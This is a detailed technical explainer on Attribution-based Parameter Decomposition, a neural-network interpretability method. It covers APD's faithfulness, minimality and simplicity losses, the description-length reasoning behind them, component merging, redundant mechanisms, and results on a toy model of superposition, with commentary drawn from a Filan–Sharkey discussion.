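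Braun and colleagues had anticipated much of this criticism and suggested replacements. One is integrated gradients, which averages the derivative over a path from the full network to a reduced one instead of taking it only at the starting point. On the pentagon, averaging the derivative of $\text{ReLU}(m^2 - 0.35)$ from $m = 0$ to $m = 1$ gives exactly 0.65. Integrated gradients would also fix the softmax example. The choice of path matters, though. For $\text{ReLU}(x(a-b))$, shrinking $b$ alone reveals its effect, but the usual path shrinks all the weights together. Then $a - b$ stays negative until both reach zero, and $b$ still gets an attribution of 0. Giving every component its own path would avoid this, but it would require many gradient calculations per component.

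The other suggestion was to learn a mask for each component on each input, a number that scales the component down as far as possible while preserving the output. SPD follows this idea fairly closely. Sharkey told Filan that the team was keen to replace gradients.

### From attributions to training

With the attributions in hand, APD keeps the $k$ components that have the largest ones and sets $s_c(x) = 1$ for these and 0 for the rest. It then adds up the selected components and runs the input through a network with that sum as its weights. This second run is the sparse forward pass. The minimality loss is the distance between its output and the target network's:

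$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}}(x) = D\Big(f(x|\theta^*),\; f\big(x\,\big|\,\textstyle\sum_{c} s_c(x)P_c\big)\Big),$$

where $D$ can be the mean squared error or, for models that output probabilities, the KL divergence. The name is slightly misleading, because the loss doesn't count components. The choice of $k$ fixes their number, and the loss measures how well that many can do the job. On the pentagon with feature 1 on, the correct component alone gives 0.65 for output 1 and 0 for the others, just as the target does, so the loss is zero.

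Training starts from random components, and Sharkey described to Filan how selection could make them specialize. Suppose two components split the target's column for feature 1, one holding 0.6 of it and the other 0.4. Their attributions are 0.54 and 0.36. With $k = 1$, only the larger one runs, and output 1 is $0.6^2 - 0.35 = 0.01$ instead of 0.65. The gradient enlarges the selected component so that it can produce the correct output alone. The two then add up to more than the target's column, and the faithfulness loss shrinks the unselected component until the selected one holds the whole column and the other holds none of it.

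Merging can also easily stall in this example. If the larger share were below 0.59, the ReLU would be off during the sparse pass, so the output would be zero and the minimality loss would give no gradient. If $k$ left room for both components, they would reproduce the output together, and the loss would give no gradient toward merging them.

The minimality loss trains only the selected components. The others are multiplied by zero in the sparse pass, so they get no gradient from this loss. The gradient also can't correct the selection itself, because $s_c(x)$ jumps between 0 and 1 and is flat everywhere else. If APD wrongly leaves out a component, that component's attribution has to change through the faithfulness loss, which trains every component, or through training on another input. Bushnaq and colleagues add that the jumps tend to make training unstable, since a tiny change in two nearly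 equal attributions can swap which component is selected.

Filan suggested also training the dropped components, so that each becomes less relevant to the input it was dropped for. Sharkey thought this might be useful and didn't recall the team trying it.

### Sharing the places across a batch

Inputs differ in how many components they use, so choosing exactly $k$ for every input can select too many for some and too few for others. For example, suppose a batch has four inputs with zero, one, one and two active features. With $k = 1$, APD would have to run a component on the input with no active features and could run only one on the input that needs two. APD therefore uses batch top-k, a technique from sparse autoencoders, which pools the attributions from the whole batch and keeps the largest ones, averaging $k$ per input. In this example, it makes four selections across the batch and can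 assign zero, one, one and two components to the respective inputs.

Since $k$ is an average, it can be a fraction. Braun and colleagues set it to 0.211 for the five-feature model, which gives 432 selections in a batch of 2,048 inputs. APD's results depend heavily on $k$.

The drawback of pooling is that it compares attributions between inputs, so their sizes matter as well as their order. If feature 1 in the pentagon model has the value 0.5 instead of 1, its component's attribution falls from 0.89 to 0.45, although the component is just as necessary. When a batch has more active features than places, the components for features with small values are left out first. When it has fewer, some places go to components that the input doesn't need.

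### Matching the inside of the network

A sparse pass can produce the right output through a different computation from the target network's, as in the one-neuron network with rescaled weights. The faithfulness loss should prevent this, but it constrains only the sum of all the components, and when attributions are imperfect, the few selected components can still compute the output differently. Braun and colleagues therefore sometimes add a loss that trains the sparse pass to reproduce some of the target network's hidden activations as well as its output. They expect this to help with deeper networks too, because the components can match the target layer by layer instead of relearning the whole computation from the output.

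But the loss should not match every intermediate value, because in theories of computation in superposition, unused mechanisms add noise to the inputs of a nonlinear function, which then filters it out. The final ReLU of the pentagon model does this. When feature 1 is on, the target's four unwanted outputs are about −0.04, −0.04, −1.16 and −1.16 before the ReLU. When only the correct component is running, all four are −0.35. The ReLU sets all these values to zero, so the outputs agree exactly. A loss that compared the values before the ReLU would give this perfect component a mean squared error of 0.3, and would reward it for including pieces of the other four columns to reproduce their noise.

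For the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, and for its two-layer version, Braun and colleagues compared the activations after the ReLU. This is sensible because the ReLU has already filtered the noise by then. They say that finding a principled rule for what to match remains an open problem. The problem is harder in larger networks, where a nonlinear function may remove only some of the noise and nobody knows in advance which part of an activation is noise.

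### Penalising attributions instead

Braun and colleagues also tried a version of APD without $k$. Its minimality loss penalises every attribution directly:

$$\mathcal{L}^{L_p}_{\text{minimality}}(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{C}|A_c(x)|^{p}, \qquad p \le 1 .$$

With $p$ below 1, this loss favours concentrating attribution in a few components. For $p = \tfrac12$, one component with an attribution of 1 gives a loss of 1, while two with attributions of 0.5 give a loss of about 1.41. Sharkey explained to Filan that the loss penalises every component for influencing the output, but penalises those with a large influence proportionally less. He considered this similar to Filan's idea of training the dropped components, though not the same.

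The variant removes a sensitive setting and sends a gradient to every component with a nonzero attribution, but in early trials it didn't work as well as top-k. The team couldn't identify why and didn't explore the variant thoroughly. One possible weakness is that the penalty depends entirely on the attributions being right. Top-k selection runs the chosen components and compares their output with the target's, so a bad choice produces an error. In the example with $\text{ReLU}(x(a-b))$, the penalty would be zero for any split of the two weights, and no other term in the loss above would reveal the mistake.

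### Why count per input and not in total?

Filan asked Sharkey why APD should minimise the number of components used on each input rather than the total number used across inputs. For example, if it uses components 1, 3 and 5 on one input and 2, 4 and 6 on another, it uses three per input but six in total.

Sharkey replied that the total should be minimised, and that APD does so indirectly. Training averages its updates over many inputs, so he expected it to favour components that several inputs can share. Filan couldn't see what would cause this, since the method would just improve components 1, 3 and 5 for the first input and 2, 4 and 6 for the second. Sharkey gave the example of two components competing for one feature. Filan restated the argument as saying that if both inputs really use the same parts of the network, training pushes both sets of components towards those parts, and the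 sets merge. Sharkey roughly agreed. Filan's version assumes that the network has real parts to converge on, which Sharkey regards as unsettled.

Filan's objection is correct about the minimality loss, because averaging over inputs can't create a preference for sharing that is absent from the loss on each input. But the faithfulness loss supplies much of that preference. If two components each hold a full copy of one mechanism, their sum contains it twice and no longer matches the target. A third component could cancel the extra copy, but its attribution would be as large as theirs, because squaring removes the sign. APD would then be liable to select it and get a wrong output. APD therefore discourages duplicates, as long as the attributions are accurate and $k$ is tight.

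A more direct answer to the question is that the total is the wrong thing to minimise. This answer comes from another example the two discussed, in which a three-layer network uses half its neurons for half its inputs and the other neurons for the remaining inputs, so it is really two networks side by side. Say each layer's matrix has rank 20, with rank 10 in each half.

| Decomposition | Components in total | Active per input | Rank active per input |
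|---|---|---|---|
| The whole network | 1 | 1 | 60 |
| One component per layer | 3 | 3 | 60 |
| Two per layer, mixing the halves | 6 | 6 | 60 |
| Two per layer, one for each half | 6 | 3 | 30 |
| One per half, across all layers | 2 | 1 | 30 |

Leaving the whole network as one component gives the smallest total number of components but explains nothing. The total rank is 60 in every row, so it can't distinguish the decompositions. Only the quantities per input show that the network divides into halves. The number of active components per input must be combined with the simplicity criterion, because it is 1 for both the whole network and the last row, and only the rank per input separates them.

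### Redundant mechanisms

Selecting as few components as possible can miss redundant mechanisms. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, point out that if either of two mechanisms is enough to produce the output, a method that looks for a minimal set favours keeping one and marking the other inactive. The resulting decomposition reproduces the network's behaviour but is incomplete. If someone tried to delete a fact from a model by removing only the mechanism that the decomposition listed, the model could still produce the fact through the other mechanism.

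Under the strict definition of "inactive", either of the two mechanisms can count as the only active one, because removing any amount of one doesn't change the output as long as the other is running.

Vigouroux and Sharkey devised a rough test for components with hidden duplicates. They removed a component from the full model and from a circuit containing only the active components, and measured the damage to each. If the component has a hidden duplicate, removing it barely affects the full model, because the duplicate compensates, but it does damage the circuit. They flagged components whose removal raised the KL divergence by less than 0.1 in the full model and more than 0.2 in the circuit. The test works only when the duplicate compensates almost completely and the damage to the circuit is clearly measurable, so it can assess only a small fraction of components.

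To check that the test could find duplicates, a toy model with two attention layers was trained to copy a number from one position to another. Each layer's contribution was switched off at random 40% of the time during training, with at least one always left on, so the model had to learn the task in both layers. The decomposition missed many of the attention components, and the test flagged them. In language models, the test found preliminary evidence of missed duplicates in a decomposition of how a four-layer model processes CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. It found no apparent sign of any in a 12-layer model's handling of two short Python prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as".

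These decompositions all came from a targeted successor to APD, which splits up only the mechanisms behind chosen inputs and puts everything else into one catch-all component. A redundant mechanism can disappear into that component, so Vigouroux and Sharkey think the problem may be worse there than in a decomposition of the whole network, though they say no current method has dealt with it. APD's minimality loss has the same problem because it penalizes only errors in the output. A large enough fixed $k$ might allow both copies to be selected, but a saturated softmax could also give both copies attributions near zero, so that noise would decide between them. The weights of an omitted copy would still have to appear somewhere in APD's sum, but if no input ever selected the component that held them, only the faithfulness loss would shape that component, and it could mix those weights with anything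 else left over.

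## Simplicity, description length and the complete loss

With $k = 1$, APD could put the whole target network in one component and set the others to zero. The faithfulness and minimality losses would both be zero, and the zero components would meet even the strict definition of "inactive", because removing them changes nothing. Only the simplicity criterion penalizes this decomposition.

### Rank as a measure of machinery

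APD measures how complicated a component is by adding up the ranks of its matrices:

$$\sum_{l} \text{rank}(P_{c,l}),$$

where $P_{c,l}$ is the part of component $c$ that belongs to weight matrix $l$. In the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, APD decomposes two matrices, each of rank 50 at most. The whole network as one component can therefore score up to 100, while a component with a single rank-one piece in each matrix scores 2.

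Sharkey told Filan that the team wasn't fully happy with this measure, though he thought it was a fairly reasonable way to capture how much machinery a component uses. He was open to more principled replacements, partly because adding up ranks across layers favours mechanisms confined to a single layer.

Filan noticed that the identity map and a strange rotation are equally simple when measured by rank, if they act on the same number of dimensions. He found this plausible, since there may be no meaningful way to match the neurons of one layer with those of the next. He was less sure about counting the ranks of two components in the same layer as if they were unrelated. Sharkey was willing to accept that, because the aim is to divide the network into objects that are as unrelated as possible.

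Rank also ignores how many neurons a component involves. A rank-one matrix that connects a thousand inputs to fifty neurons counts as no more complex than one that connects a single input to a single neuron. This is deliberate, since APD isn't supposed to favour neurons, but a person trying to interpret the larger component might not find it as simple.

APD favours low-rank components but does not require every component to have rank one. Sharkey's reason is the circle that some language models use to represent the days of the week. Seven separate directions can describe the circle, but a single two-dimensional object is more succinct, and an operation such as "move on one day" is a rank-two rotation of the whole plane. APD therefore needs a way to decide when extra rank is worth having.

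### Counting the bits

Braun and colleagues count the bits needed to report which components a network used on an input, and how strongly. Suppose that every component is a single rank-one matrix. A dense report lists all $C$ attributions at $\alpha$ bits each. With $C = 128$ and $\alpha = 8$, that takes 1,024 bits. A sparse report lists only the active components, using $\log_2 C = 7$ bits for each component's name and 8 for its attribution. With three active components, it takes 45 bits. The sparse report is shorter until more than 68 components are active.

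Now take a rank-two component, and treat it as two rank-one pieces that always run together. As separate components they take $2 \times (7 + 8) = 30$ bits. As one component they need only one name, so they take $7 + 2 \times 8 = 23$. Extending this to any rank gives the description length of an input:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDL}}(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} a_c(x)\Big(\log_2 C + \alpha\sum_{l}\text{rank}(P_{c,l})\Big),$$

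where $a_c(x)$ is 1 if component $c$ has a nonzero attribution and 0 otherwise. Multiplying out the bracket gives two terms. One is $\log_2 C$ times the number of active components, which is the ideal form of the minimality loss. The other is $\alpha$ times their total rank, the ideal form of the simplicity loss. The faithfulness loss doesn't come out of this count, and Braun and colleagues add it separately.

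In the five-feature model of superposition, for example, each feature is on 5% of the time, so on average 0.25 features are active. Identifying one of five components takes $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. If each component holds one column of the weight matrix, the average cost is $0.25 \times (2.32 + 8) = 2.6$ bits per input. If one component holds the whole matrix, it has rank 2 and runs whenever any feature is on, which happens 22.6% of the time, so the cost is $0.226 \times (2.32 + 16) = 4.1$ bits. The useful decomposition, with one column per component, therefore has the shorter description, as intended.

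The formula leaves out the description length of the components themselves, which the minimum description length principle would normally include. The components are described only once, so this omission matters less as the number of inputs grows.

A more serious doubt concerns counting $\alpha$ bits for each rank. Someone who already has a copy of a rank-two component and wants to know only whether it ran doesn't need a second number. One can reply that a two-dimensional component does different things in different parts of its plane, so a single number wouldn't, for example, distinguish Tuesday from Friday in a component that handles days of the week. But APD calculates only one attribution per component, regardless of rank. So counting bits by rank is a sensible modelling choice, though the description length principle doesn't require it.

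### When two pieces should become one

The formula implies a rule for merging, which Braun and colleagues describe but don't calculate. Suppose two rank-one pieces are each active on a fraction $f$ of inputs, and both are active on a fraction $q$. As separate components, they cost on average

$$2f(\log_2 C + \alpha).$$

Merging them saves a name whenever both are needed, but the merged component has to run in full even when only one half is needed. It runs on a fraction $2f - q$ of inputs and costs

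$$(2f - q)(\log_2 C + 2\alpha).$$

The second expression is smaller than the first when

$$\frac{q}{f} > \frac{2\alpha}{\log_2 C + 2\alpha}.$$

The left side is the chance that one piece is active given that the other is. With $C = 128$ and $\alpha = 8$, the threshold is $16/23$, or about 0.70. Suppose each piece is active on 10% of inputs, so that the separate components have a total description length of 3.0 bits. If the pieces are active together on 8% of inputs, the merged component takes 2.76 bits and they should merge, but at 6% it takes 3.22 bits and they should stay separate.

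Braun and colleagues state what should happen at the two extremes of $\alpha$, which gives a check on the rule. They say that all the components merge into the original network at $\alpha = 0$. The threshold is then zero, so any two pieces that ever run together should merge. This matches their claim except for pieces that never run together, whose description length is the same whether or not they merge. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, they say that all the components become rank one. The threshold then approaches 1, which matches their claim except for pieces that always run together. Merging those pieces leaves one fewer component to name each time they run and adds no unnecessary rank, so it shortens the description at every finite $\alpha$. This exception matters because it covers a layer that applies one linear map to every input, which Braun and colleagues want to keep as a single component.

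Filan worried that APD might put a car's steering wheel and speedometer in the same component, because both are in use whenever the car is on and describing them together adds no complexity. By this rule it would, at any $\alpha$, unless the inputs included situations in which only one of them matters.

When two pieces are active at different frequencies, the rarer one can stay separate even if it never runs alone. Suppose one piece is active on 10% of inputs and the other on 2%, always alongside the first. They take $0.12 \times 15 = 1.8$ bits separately and $0.10 \times 23 = 2.3$ bits merged. With these settings, such a pair should merge only if the common piece is less than 1.875 times as frequent as the rare one. Large components are also harder to extend. If two equally frequent groups have a total rank of 10, the threshold for merging rises from 0.70 to 0.92, because running the unneeded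 half wastes more bits.

### Does a network have one decomposition?

By this measure, the right decomposition depends on $\alpha$, and Braun and colleagues accept this. They call $\alpha$ effectively a setting that controls the resolution. For $C = 128$ and two equally frequent rank-one pieces:

| Bits per rank ($\alpha$) | Merge if the chance of running together exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.70 |
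| 32 | 0.90 |

Two pieces that run together 80% of the time count as one mechanism at 8 bits of precision and two at 32 bits, an ordinary precision for numbers in a computer. The number of available components, $C$, has a smaller effect. Raising it from 128 to 1,024 lowers the threshold at 8 bits from 0.70 to 0.62, even if the extra components are never used.

How much the choice of $\alpha$ matters depends on the network. If every pair of pieces were active together either at most 5% of the time or at least 99% of the time, any $\alpha$ between about 0.2 and 340 would give the same result for each pair, and it would be reasonable to say that the network has natural divisions. If these frequencies were spread evenly between 0 and 1, every change in $\alpha$ would change the result for some pair. To test which case is closer to the truth, one could decompose a network at several values of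 $\alpha$ and check which components persist.

Filan had expected the description length principle to settle such choices by itself, as it can settle how complicated a curve to fit to some data. Sharkey replied that it can't do so directly when some quantities are continuous. One has to fix the acceptable error and the level of simplicity first, and then find how few active components are enough. He expected to find a good Pareto frontier, a set of decompositions that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another, but he wasn't sure there would be a single best one. That seems right, but decompositions still aren't all equally good, because most are longer than necessary once $\alpha$, $C$ and the inputs are fixed.

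APD's successors use the merging rule more directly than APD does. SPD trains only rank-one pieces, and when Bushnaq and colleagues introduced it, they said that a later step should group these pieces by combining the sparse and dense codes from the APD paper. In the language-model work, Bushnaq and colleagues built such a step, an algorithm that starts with every piece in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups. It picks the pair at random but strongly favours merges that shorten the description, so that one unlucky early merge is less likely to spoil the rest. It continues until one group is left, then goes back to the point where merging stopped shortening the description.

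For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the rank of a merged group is the sum of its members' ranks. This sum can be too high. In the five-feature model, each column has rank one, so the sum is five, but the columns together have rank two. The assumption therefore overestimates the description length of some merged groups, which favours smaller components.

### A smooth substitute for rank

APD can't train on the ideal loss because rank changes only in jumps. A diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.001 has rank two, as does one with entries 1 and 1. Shrinking the 0.001 slightly doesn't change the rank, so the gradient of the rank is zero and does nothing to remove the second direction. In practice, as Filan remarked, a little noise gives any matrix full rank.

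APD therefore uses singular values, which are the sizes of the rank-one pieces in a singular value decomposition. The matrix with rows $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, whose decomposition appeared earlier, has singular values 3 and 1. The number of nonzero singular values is the rank. APD raises each singular value to a power $p$ and adds up the results:

$$\|M\|_p^p = \sum_m \sigma_m^{\,p}, \qquad 0 < p \le 1 .$$

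This is the Schatten $p$-norm of the matrix, raised to the power $p$. (Below $p = 1$ it is strictly a "quasi-norm".) As $p$ approaches 0, every nonzero singular value contributes nearly 1, so the sum approaches the rank. At $p = 1$ it is just the sum of the singular values. A few cases show the difference:

| Singular values | Rank | Cost at $p = 0.1$ | Cost at $p = 0.9$ | Cost at $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
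| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.41 and 0 | 1 | 1.04 | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| 1 and 0.01 | 2 | 1.63 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 2.14 | 3.73 | 4 |

The matrices in the first two rows have the same sum of squared entries, but the simplicity loss is lower for the one with rank 1, as intended in APD. The last row shows that doubling a matrix nearly doubles the loss at $p = 0.9$, even though the rank stays the same. Braun and colleagues used $p = 0.9$ or $p = 1$ in all their experiments, so their simplicity loss penalises large weights as a side effect of penalising high rank.

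A smaller $p$ would follow the rank more closely, but below $p = 1$ the penalty is no longer convex. Giampouras, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2020) explain in *A novel variational form of the Schatten-p quasi-norm* that this makes it harder to minimise and harder to prove anything about the result. Braun and colleagues reported that changing $p$ usually had little effect on their results.

### Avoiding the singular value decomposition

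Computing singular values is slow. For the 50-neuron network, APD trained 130 components with two matrices each for 40,000 steps, so decomposing every matrix at every step would have required more than 10 million singular value decompositions.

APD avoids this by never storing a component's matrices whole. It stores each one as a sum of outer products,

$$P_{c,l} = \sum_m u_m v_m^\top ,$$

and trains the vectors $u_m$ and $v_m$. A single outer product has one nonzero singular value, which is the length of $u_m$ times the length of $v_m$. APD therefore replaces the Schatten cost with

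$$\sum_m \big(\|u_m\|\,\|v_m\|\big)^p .$$

The APD paper writes this as a double sum over the squared entries of the two vectors, which factors into the product of their squared lengths.

The two penalties are equal when the outer products are those of a singular value decomposition. Other ways of writing the same matrix can have a higher penalty. For example, the matrix with rows $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ can be written with one outer product for each row. Each has size $\sqrt5$, so at $p = 0.9$ the total penalty is 4.13, compared with 3.69 for the singular value decomposition. Giampouras and colleagues proved that no way of writing a matrix as a sum of outer products has a lower penalty than the matrix's Schatten penalty, and that the singular value decomposition always achieves this minimum. Lowering the penalty on the vectors during training therefore moves them towards the singular vectors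 without calculating the singular vectors directly. Giampouras and colleagues also found conditions under which writing the matrix this way adds no bad stopping points for training, but their analysis covers fitting a single matrix and not APD, where many components compete and the selection keeps changing.

The value of $p$ determines whether the simplicity loss penalizes duplicates. Splitting a rank-one piece of size 1 into two equal halves raises the loss from 1 to $2 \times 0.5^{0.9} = 1.07$ at $p = 0.9$, but leaves it at 1 when $p = 1$. The same is true if the halves are in two different components, provided that APD selects both. The ideal description length would add at least $\log_2 C$ bits to identify the second component. The practical loss omits this term, so it provides only a weak incentive, or none, to gather a mechanism into one component. The limit $k$ on the number of active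 components provides that incentive instead.

### The complete loss and one training step

APD minimises a weighted sum of its three losses,

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}}(x) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}}(x),$$

in which the simplicity loss adds up the size costs of the selected components:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}}(x) = \sum_{c} s_c(x)\sum_{l,m}\big(\|u_{c,l,m}\|\,\|v_{c,l,m}\|\big)^p .$$

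The practical loss penalizes size only in the components that APD selects. Its $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights that the researcher picks by hand. $\alpha$ no longer stands for a number of bits, and $\beta$ multiplies an error in the output instead of a number of components. The threshold of 0.70 therefore doesn't apply to the practical loss, where the resolution depends on $k$ and the weights together. The variant of APD without $k$ multiplies each component's size penalty by a power of that component's attribution, which is closer to the original formula.

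Braun and colleagues used these weights:

| Target network | Faithfulness | Minimality ($\beta$) | Simplicity ($\alpha$) | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.9 |
| 100 functions, one layer | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 100 functions, two layers | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Network built by hand | 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The two networks that compute 100 functions also have a loss on their hidden activations, with a weight of 1. The ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$ ranges from 0.7 to 10, and the derivation predicts none of these numbers.

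One training step goes as follows.

1. Run a batch of inputs through the target network, then run the backward passes that give the attributions.
2. Select components by batch top-k and run the sparse forward pass.
3. Calculate the minimality loss from the difference between the two outputs, the simplicity loss from the lengths of the selected components' vectors, and the faithfulness loss from the sum of all the components.
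4. Run a backward pass from the total loss, and shift every $u$ and $v$ slightly in the direction that lowers it.

For the one-layer network with 100 functions, Braun and colleagues also rescaled every $u$ to length one at each step, so that the size of each piece depended only on its $v$. They thought other settings would have made this unnecessary.

### Where the terms conflict

Minimality and simplicity conflict when $k$ is too small. Suppose two features are on but only one component can be active. A component that contains both mechanisms gets the output right, but the simplicity penalty then includes both mechanisms whenever either is needed. If inputs with both features on are common enough, or $\beta$ is large enough, the total loss is lower with the two mechanisms merged. Braun and colleagues saw more merged components when they lowered $k$ on the 50-neuron network. If $k$ is too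 large, a mechanism can spread over two components, and the added penalty of 7% or nothing does little to prevent it.

Simplicity also conflicts with both other losses over the size of the components. A network with one weight is enough to show this. Let the target weight be 1, the input always 1, and let one component hold the value $s$. With $p = 1$, $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the loss is

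$$(1-s)^2 + (1-s)^2 + 0.2s .$$

The first term is faithfulness and the second is minimality. Both are zero at $s = 1$, but the total is lowest at $s = 0.95$. Near $s = 1$ the squared errors are tiny, while the size penalty falls steadily as $s$ shrinks, so a little shrinkage always lowers the total.

A second component makes the shrinkage worse. If it holds the missing amount, $1 - s$, the two components sum exactly to the target and the faithfulness loss is zero for every $s$. With $k = 1$ and $s$ above one half, APD doesn't select the second component, so the simplicity loss doesn't penalize its size. Only the minimality loss now limits the shrinkage, and the value of $s$ that minimizes the total loss falls from 0.95 to 0.9.

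Braun and colleagues found that their components came out too small, and they suspected a trade-off between the minimality and simplicity losses. Bushnaq and colleagues emphasised faithfulness. If components point in the right directions but are too small, they no longer sum to the target's weights, and other components have to make up the difference. The one-weight example suggests that both explanations are right, and that when other components compensate, this removes one of the two forces that limit the shrinkage. SPD avoids the conflict by starting from rank-one pieces, which need no simplicity loss, and by penalising a piece for being needed rather than for being large.

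## Results on the toy model of superposition

Braun and colleagues first tested APD on the toy model of superposition, the network behind the pentagon example. It computes

$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b),$$

where $x$ lists the values of the features and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The model uses $W$ to compress the input and $W^\top$ to expand it again, and $W$ has one column for each feature and one row for each dimension of the middle layer. A feature that is on, which happens 5% of the time, takes a random value between 0 and 1.

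Braun and colleagues used two sizes of the toy model, one with five features in two dimensions and one with 40 features in ten dimensions. Inputs to the larger model have two active features on average.

### The expected components

As in the earlier examples, the right decomposition should have one component per feature. The component for feature $c$ is $W_{:,c}\,e_c^\top$, where $W_{:,c}$ is column $c$ of $W$ and $e_c$ has a 1 in position $c$ and zeros elsewhere. These rank-one components sum to $W$. When only feature $c$ is on, the other columns contribute nothing to the compression, because their features are zero. In the expansion they contribute only interference, which the ReLU should remove.

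On the pentagon with arrows of length 1 and a bias of −0.35, these components even meet the strict definition of "inactive" when one feature is on. If feature 1 has the value 1 and we scale a neighbouring feature's column by any $m$ between 0 and 1, the neighbour's output before the ReLU is $0.31m - 0.35$. For a feature on the far side, it is $-0.81m - 0.35$. Both are negative for every such $m$, so the ReLU outputs zero and no combination of partial removals changes the final output.

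The model uses $W$ twice, so each component has two effects. In the compression, component $c$ maps feature $c$ to a vector in the middle layer. In the expansion, it takes the dot product of the middle layer's activations with that vector and adds the result to output $c$. The five vectors lie in a two-dimensional activation space, so they can't be linearly independent, but the components themselves are five linearly independent vectors in the ten-dimensional space of $W$'s entries.

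This test is easy in one respect. Each weight belongs entirely to one component, so APD doesn't have to divide weights between components, and anyone who thought of splitting $W$ into its columns would have the answer without any training. The experiment tests whether APD can find that split from a random start, using losses that aren't defined in terms of columns.

### Why standard factorisations miss them

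A singular value decomposition of $W$ has at most as many pieces as the rank of $W$, which is two for the small model and ten for the larger. For the pentagon, one piece could hold the horizontal coordinates of all five arrows and the other the vertical coordinates. If feature 1's arrow is horizontal, that feature needs only the first piece, but every other feature needs both. A regular pentagon gives two equal singular values (about 1.58), so any two perpendicular axes work equally well.

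Braun and colleagues say that non-negative matrix factorisation, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces without negative entries, has the same limit. The pentagon has negative coordinates, so the method doesn't directly apply to it. For a two-row matrix without negative entries, the limit comes more from normal practice than from mathematics. The five separate columns would be a valid factorisation into five pieces, but two pieces already reproduce the matrix exactly, and nothing in the method favours five.

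Both methods also use only the matrix, but the right split also depends on the inputs. If all five features were always on together, $W$ should stay a single component. APD trains on the inputs, so it can in principle distinguish that case from one where the features are sparse.

### Scores for direction and length

Braun and colleagues compared the learned components with the columns of $W$ using two scores. The first is the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). For each column of $W$, it takes the component whose corresponding column points most nearly the same way, and averages the cosines of the angles between them:

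$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{c}\frac{P_{c,:,j}\cdot W_{:,j}}{\|P_{c,:,j}\|\,\|W_{:,j}\|},$$

where $n$ is the number of features and $P_{c,:,j}$ is column $j$ of component $c$. A score of 1 means that every direction is exactly right. The second score, the mean L2 ratio (ML2R), compares lengths:

$$\text{ML2R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\|P_{c(j),:,j}\|}{\|W_{:,j}\|},$$

where $c(j)$ is the best-aligned component for column $j$. A component that held exactly 90% of its column would have a cosine of 1 and a ratio of 0.9.

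Bushnaq and colleagues later trained their own copies of both target networks and calculated the same scores for SPD:

| Target network | APD, direction | APD, length | SPD, direction | SPD, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

APD recovers the directions very accurately. Its cosines of 0.998 and 0.996 correspond to angles of 3.6 and 5.1 degrees. With random columns, five components in two dimensions would score about 0.79, and the 50 components that APD started with on the larger model would score about 0.66 in ten dimensions.

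However, neither score measures whether APD has separated the features. If one component contained the whole of $W$, each of its columns would match the target perfectly and both scores would be 1. The evidence for separation comes from Braun and colleagues' plots of the individual components, which show that each component of the small model corresponds to one feature. The scores are more informative for SPD, since a rank-one piece can't match two columns that lie along different lines.

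The small model gives the clearest picture, but it was the harder one to decompose. Braun and colleagues call APD's training on it very brittle, and even the target network was somewhat brittle to train. For this model, they had to take the attributions from the sum of the components instead of from the target network. The components sum to $W$ by the end of training, so the change should make no difference at that point and must have helped by altering the path that training took.

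Sharkey explained to Filan that gradient descent is bad at moving vectors past each other in a plane, where they easily interfere, and that more dimensions give them room. He thought the larger model was easier but still hard. SPD needed less tuning, and its results were consistent across random starts. On the small model, it used five of its 20 available rank-one pieces and left the other 15 with almost no weight.

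### Why the components shrink

A length ratio of 0.893 means that the average component is missing about 11% of its column. The model uses the column twice, which increases the effect on the output. On the idealised pentagon, a component with 0.893 of its column would return $0.893^2 - 0.35 = 0.45$ for a fully active feature, when the target returns 0.65. Since Braun and colleagues found that the components sum to $W$, the missing weight must be in other components. Deleting the component for one feature would then also remove a little of another.

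The steps are the same as in the earlier one-weight example. The simplicity loss makes an active component slightly too small. Once another component makes up the difference, the components again sum to the target network's weights, and the faithfulness loss no longer pushes the first component to grow back.

Storing the remainder in another component increases that component's size penalty, which applies whenever APD selects it. The increase is smaller when the two features' arrows aren't perpendicular, though neither paper calculates this. Suppose a tenth of feature 1's column is moved into the component for feature 3, whose arrow is 144 degrees away. The first component's size falls from 1 to 0.9, while the second's rises from 1 to only 1.06. If the two features are equally common, the average penalty falls. With perpendicular arrows, the second component's size would rise to exactly 1.1,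 and the average penalty would stay the same. A crowded middle layer therefore strengthens the incentive for shrinkage. So does a spare component that APD never selects, and the larger model's run began with ten more components than features.

Braun and colleagues suspected that crowding contributes in a different way, through noise in the target's output, in addition to the general conflict between the minimality and simplicity losses. If features 1 and 3 of the pentagon are both fully on, the target returns 0.27 for feature 2, which is off, and zero for everything else. The correct components for features 1 and 3 return zero everywhere. The minimality loss counts the missing 0.27 as an error, so components can lower it by including some of feature 2's column. If every component picked up 2.5% of each of the other four columns, only 90% of each column would be left for its own component.

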